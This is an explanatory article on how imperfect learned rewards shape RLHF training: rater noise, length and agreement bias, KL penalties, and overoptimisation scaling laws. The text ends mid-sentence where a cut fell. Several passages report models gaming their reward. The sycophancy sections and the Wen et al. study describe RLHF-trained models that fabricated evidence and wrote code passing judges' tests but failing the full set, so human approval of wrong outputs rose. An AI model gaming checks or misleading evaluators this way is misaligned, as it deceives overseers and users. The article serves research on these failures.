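# Deliberately under-weighting imperfect learned reward signals in AI training

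## Learned rewards and what it means to give one less weight

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers collect ratings, fit a second network (the reward model) to predict them, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a good tone. Its weakness is that the score predicts what raters would approve of, and raters make mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand that was meant to learn to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object because this looked the same in the images as reaching for it.

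A developer who knows that the score is imperfect can train on it at full strength or deliberately give it less weight. Economists have studied much the same choice in pay schemes based on flawed measures of performance. For language models, the meaning of "less weight" depends on how the score is produced and how training uses it.

### From paired ratings to a score

A rater usually sees a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, but nobody can tell from that choice alone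 how strong the preference was, or whether the name, the caution or the length decided it.

To turn such choices into numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model. Every output has a reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is a logistic function of the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A gap of 1 raises the higher-reward output's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They train it to minimise the average of −log P(preferred output wins) over all the rated pairs. This loss is 0.13 for a pair in which the preferred output leads by 2 and 2.13 for one in which it trails by 2, so most of the correction comes from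 pairs the model ranks wrongly.

The formula uses only the gaps between rewards, so adding one constant to every reward changes no predicted preference, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey. The unit of reward is also a convention, defined as the gap at which a rater chooses the better output 73% of the time. Liu and his co-authors describe an extension in which each rater has a reliability that multiplies the gap. If every rater became half as reliable and the developers still fitted the ordinary model, the fitted gaps would shrink by half even though the quality of the outputs hadn't changed. A learned reward therefore has no natural full strength from which a developer could subtract.

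### Training against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model involves no further training of the language model. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n puts more optimization pressure on the score because rare, high-scoring outputs have more chances to appear. Rejection sampling selects outputs in a similar way, then fine-tunes the language model on them.

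In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs) generates outputs for a prompt. The reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. OpenAI first trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became the template, to follow instructions using about 10,000 examples. It then used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and, by Lambert's count, 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

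If nothing restrains this loop, the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance. They measure distance by the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before reward training. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, in units called nats. It is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows large when the policy often produces outputs that the reference policy would almost never produce. The usual objective is then to maximise

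w × (expected learned reward) − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy)

Here w is the weight on the learned reward, and β is the coefficient of the penalty. Most textbooks leave out w, which is the same as setting it to 1.

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over the policy's outputs, so they combine into one. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − (w/β)r, where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. Up to a constant, that average is itself a KL divergence, between the policy and the distribution

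π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(w × r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when two distributions coincide, so π* is the best policy. In words: take each output's reference probability, multiply it by exp(w × reward / β), and renormalise.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior and the exponential of the scaled reward is the evidence. Under this interpretation, lowering w/β means treating the reward model's score as weaker evidence about which outputs are good.

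To illustrate the formula, suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. A is a terse answer, with a reference probability of 70% and a learned reward of 0. B is a fuller answer, with a probability of 25% and a reward of 1. C is the fuller answer padded with flattery, with a probability of 5% and a reward of 2.

| w/β | A | B | C | Expected learned reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
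| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 33% | 11% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 3% | 97% | 1.97 | 2.79 |

Each increase of 1 in w/β multiplies the odds of C against B by e, about 2.7. C starts out a fifth as likely as B and becomes the more likely of the two before w/β reaches 2. B's probability rises at first and then falls almost to zero. The expected learned reward increases with each row of the table, but if C's extra point comes from flattery that doesn't benefit users, true quality falls in the lower rows.

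Best-of-n also shifts probability toward higher-reward responses, but does so by drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. With n = 4, C is selected whenever it appears among the four draws, which happens 19% of the time. B is selected 57% of the time and A 24%. With n = 16, C is selected 56% of the time, B 44% and A 0.3%.

Real training runs only approximate π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the common algorithms optimise substitutes for this objective. It also observes that the objective covers verifiable rewards, which come from a fixed check such as a known answer, so the formula does not distinguish a reliable reward from a doubtful one.

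### Why a smaller number may change nothing

Suppose a developer decides to trust the reward model half as much and multiplies every score by 0.5. If the learned reward is the only term in the objective, the best policy does not change. C still has the top score, best-of-n selects it just as often, and the policy that maximises expected reward still puts all its probability on it. Halving the scores halves the gradient, so plain gradient descent takes longer to reach that policy. Adam, a widely used optimiser, mostly removes the delay because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

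Some reinforcement-learning algorithms cancel the constant even earlier. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for each prompt and converts each reward into an "advantage", which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and halving the rewards leaves these advantages unchanged. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size, which helps explain why people keep it, but the division also removes any scaling that a developer applied on purpose. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this problem with its own method, KAPPO, which scales right-or-wrong rewards by a different amount for each prompt. Standardising within the group cancelled that scaling, while subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard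 deviation preserved it. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), omitting the division and using a direct KL penalty brings GRPO's objective close to the standard RLHF objective, in which w/β has its usual meaning.

The exact solution depends on w and β only through their ratio, so in theory halving w is equivalent to doubling β. In practice, the two changes can have different effects. The standard implementation of GRPO, as Lambert describes it, places the KL penalty in the loss, outside the normalised rewards. Halving w therefore has no effect, while doubling β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Early RLHF code used a controller that raised or lowered β during training to keep the KL divergence at a target. Lowering w then caused the controller to lower β, and the policy ended up at the same distance from the reference as before. This problem is now rarer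 because most current implementations keep β fixed.

A weight therefore has an effect only relative to another term, which can be the KL penalty or a second reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when developers add several rewards together under plain GRPO, the result depends on their relative scales. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines yes-or-no marks from checklists with unbounded scores from a reward model to train a medical model. A weight of one half on each would mean little until both were in common units, so the method first sets those units using outputs that the policy generates before reward training begins.

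Even if a reward's share is small in common units, it can grow during training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes training language-model agents using GRPO with a small extra reward added to the main one. When every attempt in a group failed, the main reward was the same for all of them, and the extra reward supplied much of the remaining variation. Dividing by the standard deviation then scaled it up to full size, with measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, so the small coefficient had no effect in those groups.

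### Holding back, or measuring better

With those cautions, a developer can give a learned reward less force in several ways:

- Lower w or raise β, which shrinks the pull of every reward gap by the same factor.
- Stop training earlier, before the policy has travelled the whole way to π*.
- Cap the reward, so that outputs above some score gain nothing from scoring higher still.
- Subtract a discount where the reward model is unsure of its own score, and leave the other scores alone.
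- Give the learned reward a smaller share in a sum with other rewards.

Lowering the weight w shrinks every score by the same proportion, whether or not the score is sound, so outputs keep the same ranking by reward as long as w is positive. A cap or a discount affects only some outputs, so it can change the ranking. A cap makes the highest scorers tie, and a discount can move an output with a doubtful score below one with a more certain score.

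Researchers disagree about whether to give a learned reward less weight. One argument for doing so is that the reward is flawed. Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF" because the reward is itself a learned model. Casper and colleagues divide RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones. The fundamental problems include people's inability to evaluate hard tasks well and outputs that mislead raters into approving of them. If they are right, some error will remain however many ratings a developer collects, and a strongly optimised policy will tend to exploit it.

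The opposite approach is to improve the measure and then optimise it. Carelessness among raters is one of the tractable problems on that list, and Liu and colleagues review methods for choosing which pairs to have rated, and by whom, so that the reward model learns more from each rating. In the invented case above, suppose that B is the output people really want and that C's flattery is worth nothing to them. With the faulty scores, B's probability peaks at 40%, near w/β = 1.3. If the developer corrects C's score to 0 and sets w/β to 5, B's probability rises to 98%.

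Correcting C's score, however, requires somebody to have noticed that it was wrong. A lower weight offers some protection even against errors that nobody has found yet, but it also weakens the training signal in every case where the reward model was right.

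## How errors in human ratings enter the reward model

In the example above, the flattering output C scored higher than it deserved. Raters could have caused this by pressing the wrong button, by judging too few pairs for their mistakes to cancel out, or by preferring flattery. Collecting more ratings fixes a shortage of data but not a preference for flattery. Pressing the wrong button, on its own, does less harm than one might expect.

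### Random flips shrink the gaps

The Bradley–Terry model allows for some inconsistency in raters' choices, but less as the reward gap between two outputs grows. At a gap of 5, the predicted chance that a rater picks the worse output is less than 1%. Attention lapses don't follow this pattern, because a tired rater can press the wrong button on an easy pair as readily as on a hard one.

Let ε be the chance that a recorded label is the reverse of what the rater meant, and p the chance that an attentive rater prefers A to B. The share of recorded labels that favour A is then

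q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

and the reward model learns a gap of log(q / (1 − q)). With ε at one quarter, the results are as follows.

| True gap | Attentive raters choosing A | Recorded labels for A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 1.05 |
| no limit | 100% | 75% | 1.10 |

If a random quarter of labels are wrong (ε = 0.25), at least a quarter will favour output B even when A is much better, so the reward model can't learn a gap larger than log 3, about 1.10. Small gaps shrink by about half and large ones by more. As long as ε is below one half, though, the probability q that a label favours A is above 50% whenever the error-free probability p is, so with unlimited ratings the better output of each pair still gets the higher reward. The policy then behaves much as if w, the weight on the learned reward,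 were lower.

This rule can fail when raters compare only some pairs of outputs. Suppose an output with a true reward of 4 is compared only with a baseline output whose true reward is 0. Its learned reward is 1.05. An output with a true reward of 3 that is linked to the same baseline through a chain of three comparisons, each with a gap of 1, gets 3 × 0.47 = 1.41 and so ranks higher. To prevent this, raters also need to compare the strong outputs with each other.

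Estimates of the flip rate vary widely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who tosses a coin. Since a coin toss gives the right label half the time, a flip rate of one quarter would mean that raters gave half of all labels without looking. They cite reports of noise above 20% in many datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the figure at 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of crowdworkers' comparisons. If all of those were random flips, no learned reward gap could exceed 0.45, but some probably aren't random. The same paper notes that disagreement rises on complex or ambiguous prompts, where a dissenting label may be a reasonable judgment between two responses of similar quality.

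A developer can estimate the flip rate, the share of comparisons with reversed labels, from the comparison data. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) fits the reward on part of the data and estimates the flip rate on the rest, because an estimate from the training data would be too low. The method works only if the true rate is below one half, because flipping 70% of the labels produces the same data as reversing every reward and flipping 30%.

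### Chance errors that stay in the score

Rating mistakes don't cancel out when the number of ratings is limited. If an opening phrase has no effect on quality and appears in only one output of each of ten training pairs, raters will still prefer the output with the phrase in seven or more pairs about 17% of the time by chance. A reward model that fitted seven wins out of ten exactly would give the phrase a bonus of log(7/3), or 0.85. Real reward models share parameters across pairs, which pulls such estimates toward zero, but they also have many features that could match the ratings by chance.

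A rater who makes a mistake on one pair may judge the next correctly, but the reward model is a fixed function, so it adds the same undeserved 0.85 whenever the phrase appears. Training can therefore find this error and exploit it whenever doing so increases the training objective. At w/β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of every output with that opening by 7/3.

Flipped ratings make small gaps even harder to detect. At a flip rate of one quarter, these gaps shrink by half while the scatter from limited data stays about the same, so a developer needs roughly four times as many ratings to see the same difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward learning on 300,000 simulated labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless choice. Learning followed the same trend as with clean labels, though a little less closely. The accompanying theory predicts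 that trend only at a larger number of comparisons.

The number of errors is also an imperfect guide to the damage. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on one dataset, with a different share of labels flipped for each. Each model in turn served as the gold reward, the stand-in for true quality, while the others served as imperfect copies. Accuracy on test pairs correlated with how well the resulting policies performed, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

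### A consistent lean changes the order

Bias differs from noise because it follows some feature of the output. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a version of the flip equation with two rates:

q = (1 − ε₀)p + ε₁(1 − p)

To apply this to length, let p be the chance that an unbiased rater prefers the longer of two outputs. Suppose raters never switch a vote from the longer output to the shorter one (ε₀ = 0), but switch 40% of votes for the shorter output to the longer one (ε₁ = 0.4). If the shorter output is better by a true gap of 1, p is 27%, but q, the chance that the recorded vote favours the longer output, is 56%. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.25 in favour of the longer, worse output. It will score a longer output above a better, shorter one whenever the true gap between them is less than log 5, about 1.61.

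If unbiased votes would split evenly between longer and shorter outputs, this bias changes only 20% of the labels, fewer than in the random case. But it reverses the order of each pair, which the random flips did not do. Collecting more ratings from the same people would make the estimate of the gap more precise without correcting it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what such a gap does to the policy when raters favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let s be the share of the reference policy's answers that agree. Under weak optimisation, that share changes by approximately

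(w/β) × s(1 − s) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

If 20% of answers initially agree with a false belief and the reward model scores agreeing answers 0.25 too high on average, training at w/β = 1 raises the share that agree to about 24%. If the reference policy almost never endorses the belief, the share barely changes, because the increase is roughly proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the initial share. Under stronger optimisation, average scores no longer reliably predict the change, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh all the rest.

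### How far raters favour length

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated on a 100-point scale for PRISM. They compared each answer only with others that the same person had rated for the same prompt. Before rating, participants had completed a survey on how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness. The survey had not asked about length, formatting or refusal language, yet these tracked the ratings at least as closely as the researchers' text-based measures of the seven qualities did.

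Some of this effect may not be bias. The median answer in PRISM had 57 words, so a longer answer may have told people more. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments also gave length less weight in their ratings, so some of the effect seems to reflect ordinary taste.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate length bias from a preference for quality. In its original comparisons, the longer output was also the intended better one 99.3% of the time, and raters chose it in 66.9% of cases. The researchers then rewrote outputs to reverse the lengths and collected 300 new judgements from 12 of the annotators. They concluded that this test still could not isolate length bias, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed quality in other ways.

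Raw preference data can favor longer responses only slightly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But a reward model can turn a slight bias into a strong one, as Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* using controlled pairs of answers. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user), they took answers to 100 questions and had a language model rewrite them to add the feature and change little else. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

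A reward model can acquire a bias that its raters don't have. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. In the training data, answers with jargon had won 54.4% of comparisons against answers without it. One plausible explanation is that jargon happened to accompany better answers, and the reward models learned to favor the jargon itself.

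People and reward models mostly agreed about lists. Raters had chosen the list 65.5% of the time in the training data, and preference models chose it in 89.5% of the controlled pairs. Part of the increase is arithmetic. When nothing else differs, a 65.5% preference implies that a list adds 0.64 to the reward, so a reward model that adds this amount scores the list higher every time.

### How far raters favour agreement

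A preference for agreement is also hard to interpret, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this by judging the user's claim as well as the answer. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three preference datasets and used a language model to score how much each answer sided with the user. Their measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

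| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from cases where agreeing was right. The worrying results for a developer are in the last column, and they depend heavily on who did the rating. Chatbot Arena collects votes from anonymous users of a public website, and those voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed a mistaken view of a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, and they leaned slightly against such answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like flattery. Even sound ratings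 could teach a reward model to favour agreement in general if most users in the data were right.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments that test the effect of agreement more directly. Participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 0.375 points higher (standard error 0.093) and trusted them more. They also became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair conflicts with other people. The responses they rated higher therefore had effects that most developers would not want.

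### Raters who get worse as the policy improves

All these measurements treat the rater's error rate as fixed, but an older experiment suggests that training can raise it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using tasks with known correct answers. They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 programming students to judge the code, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned bonuses for being right.

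| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest unit tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Judges of code spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the judges had not become lazier. The trained question-answering model fabricated evidence that people found more convincing and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that passed the judges' own tests but failed the full set. When the researchers trained on the correct answers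 instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

The programming result calls for caution because its reward was a fixed check that imitated hurried judges. The models were also small by today's standards, and the judges had limited time. Even so, the experiment suggests that raters' bias measured on outputs from before training may understate their bias on outputs from after training.

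### Corrections during fitting

Developers can try to correct for these errors while they fit the reward model. The simplest method, label smoothing, trains the model toward a target of, say, 90% for the preferred output instead of 100%. The score gap for a memorised pair then stops growing at log 9, about 2.2, whereas plain training would keep increasing it. But label smoothing further shrinks gaps that random flips have already shrunk. With a true gap of 2 and a flip rate of one quarter, it reduces the learned gap from 0.80 to 0.63.

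A noise-corrected loss does the opposite and stretches the gaps back out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model and trains the policy on the rated pairs. If the label favours A, and L(A) and L(B) are the ordinary losses for a win by A or by B, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

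Averaged over random flips, the unwanted terms cancel, leaving the ordinary loss on clean labels. With unlimited data, this recovers the true gap of 2, provided that the developer knows ε and that it is the same for every pair. If the true flip rate is 10% but the developer assumes 25%, the correction implies that A should win 111% of the time when the true gap is 2. No gap is large enough to produce that win rate, so training increases the gap without limit. On limited data, the subtracted term also lets the loss on a memorised pair fall without limit. The guide puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%, far below the estimate of 39% for HH-RLHF, so a developer could easily assume the wrong rate.

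Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) confirm that methods which assume a positive flip rate perform worse when that assumption is wrong. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) avoids the need to know ε by using losses for which L(A) and L(B) add up to a constant. Random flips then rescale and shift the average loss, but the best reward function does not change for any flip rate below one half. However, a score gap no longer translates into the odds of winning a comparison.

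None of these methods corrects a consistent bias, and the noise-corrected loss can strengthen one. In the length example, raters reversed 20% of the labels, all in the same direction. A developer who treated that as random noise and set ε to 0.2 would widen the learned gap in favour of the worse output from 0.25 to 0.41.

Developers can correct for a known bias, such as length, by estimating how the score depends on it and removing that part. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that this leaves open whether people's real preferences are independent of length. Users sometimes ask for detail, and thorough answers tend to be longer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used school mathematics problems, whose answers can be longer without being less correct, and found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers while some leading ones now penalise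 them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing 2025 work by Bu and colleagues, reports that two kinds of length correction lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where raters had good reason to prefer the longer response. It also argues that correcting one bias pushes the policy toward others that the reward model still rewards.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded or jargon-filled version of a response is labelled as worse. The reward model's disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained, and performance on a standard benchmark changed little. This method relies on the developer's judgement that the added feature never helps.

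### What it costs to find a rare bias

Raters may be reliable on most prompts and biased on a few, such as questions about an unfamiliar branch of medicine. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculates how many queries a developer needs to settle which output is better on those prompts. The number is on the order of 1/(fδ²), where f is the share of prompts affected and δ is the distance between the raters' choice probability and 50%. Halving f therefore doubles the number of queries, and halving δ quadruples it.

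For example, if f = 1% and δ = 0.1, the majority of 115 ratings on affected prompts is reliable enough to cut the expected loss from a wrong guess to a tenth. Only one prompt in a hundred is affected, so the developer has to draw about 11,500 prompts to find those 115. If somebody can flag the affected prompts in advance, raters only need to judge those, but the developer still has to search through the rest.

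The working paper describes experiments but reports no results, and its set-up has a gap. It compares two possible worlds that differ in which output is truly better and in whether raters favour that output. As the paper defines them, these two differences cancel out, so the labels are identical in both worlds and no number of queries could distinguish them. The figure of 11,500 queries applies only if something observable differs, such as the verdicts of slower, better-informed judges on the same pairs. A developer who suspects a rare bias therefore needs a second source of judgement as well as a larger sample.

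## How true quality rises and falls under optimisation, and where to stop

The learned reward keeps rising even after training starts to do harm, so a developer who watches only that number can't tell when the harm begins. Finding out requires judging the same outputs a second way at many points during training, and that many human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

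### A reward model in place of the raters

Their gold reward came from the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT. For each of 100,000 pairs of outputs, they always recorded the one with the higher gold reward as the winner, so the labels contained no random flips. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT.

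The learned reward went on rising as optimisation continued. The gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gain in gold reward over that policy was close to

- d(a − c·d) for best-of-n
- d(a − c·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a measures how strongly quality rises at first and c how fast the gain wears away. Each method and each reward model has its own fitted values. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted, so the formulas describe the fall without explaining it. The one for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula did pass a real test, though. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000.

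For best-of-n, the distance follows from n alone. Rank all outputs by learned reward, and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The reference policy draws every position equally often, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density over the selected outputs is

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

so a tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, review proofs that this figure is an upper bound in general and exact under some conditions. Ties in the ranking make the true distance smaller. With the three possible outputs from the first section, the best of 16 lies 1.58 nats from the reference policy, and the formula gives 1.84.

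Reinforcement learning covers distance much faster. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. Reinforcement learning also took more distance to produce a given gain or a given amount of harm. You therefore can't tell from distance which of the two methods has optimised harder. The two curves looked much more alike when plotted against the learned reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold reward at its peak.

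The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave erratically. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 outputs was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 gave a pothole as the answer, and its gold reward was slightly higher than the sponge's.

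### Where the peaks lie

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2c·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2c), where the gain is a²/(4c). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − c·log d − c, so the peak is at log d = a/c − 1, where the gain is c·d.

To illustrate best-of-n, take a = 0.8 and c = 0.16, which are invented values chosen for easy arithmetic. The peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats and an n near 1,400.

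| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.81 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a hundred samples give 94% of the largest possible gain with a fourteenth of the samples needed to reach the peak. On these numbers, a developer who draws 4 or 16 samples is not overoptimising and would lose quality by optimising less.

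The peak is harder to locate with reinforcement learning, because its distance depends exponentially on a/c. If a = 0.8 and c = 0.3 (again invented values), the peak is at d = 5.3, or 28 nats. If c is 0.25, the peak moves to 81 nats. A developer who believes that c is 0.25 when it is really 0.3 trains too far and loses 20% of the available gain. A developer who makes the opposite mistake stops too early and loses 10%.

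In reinforcement learning, stopping at half the distance to the peak keeps 85% of the maximum gain, and going to twice the distance to the peak keeps 61%. For best-of-n, the figures are 75% and 0%. If a developer knows the peak only to within a factor of two, these formulas favour stopping before it rather than after it.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every reward-model size, with only c falling as size increased. A lower c raises the peak and moves it further out, so a distance that ruins a policy trained on a small reward model may be safe with a large one.

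More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons worked much better.

The study found, surprisingly, that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between learned and gold reward. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a rule. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses this result alongside a later one for direct alignment methods such as DPO, in which a model of 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one of 1 billion.

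*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used newer models to study how far a policy should go for a given amount of rating data. A model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold reward, and the learned reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The researchers varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found the best n up to 8,192 for each. The gain at the best n rose almost linearly with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, a linear fit to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation. A fit to log M did nearly as well, while a fit to M explained 57.1%.

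The accompanying theory treats the true rewards as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It sets two ceilings on the gain:

- σ√(2K), where K is the distance in nats
- σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all outputs that could answer a given prompt

The second ceiling exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and provide no information about the rest, so going beyond a distance of roughly log(pM) brings no further gain. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this ceiling by 2.3 nats. Best-of-n can then use about ten times as many samples, because its distance also grows with log n.

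This theory explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it turns into a loss. In the theory, the learned reward is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, and its expected value always equals the expected true reward. Optimising such a reward past a certain distance brings no further gain but does no damage. True quality can fall only if the reward model has errors that the best estimate from the same data would not have.

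### Why quality falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant from 2018, which separates four ways in which this can happen:

- Regressional failure comes from noise. If the learned reward is true quality plus random error, the highest scorers owe part of their lead to luck and are less good than their scores suggest.
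- Extremal failure comes from leaving the range where the measure worked. Longer answers may be better at the lengths raters saw, and the reward model goes on rewarding length far beyond them.
- Causal failure comes from changing something that merely accompanies quality. Informative answers tend to be long, but adding words doesn't add information.
- Adversarial failure occurs when the policy actively manipulates the measure.

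Gao and his co-authors attribute the fall in true quality mainly to extremal failure, partly by elimination. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, selecting on the learned reward keeps raising true quality, though by less than the score suggests. This regressional error can lower a, but it can't make true quality fall. They expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure, and they thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure. Their interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and heavy-tailed error could also produce a fall.

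Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show how leaving the familiar range can enlarge an error. They take the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on outputs like those it was trained on and multiply it by an amplification factor. When the prompts stay the same, the factor for a single prompt is

√(sum over outputs of new probability² / old probability)

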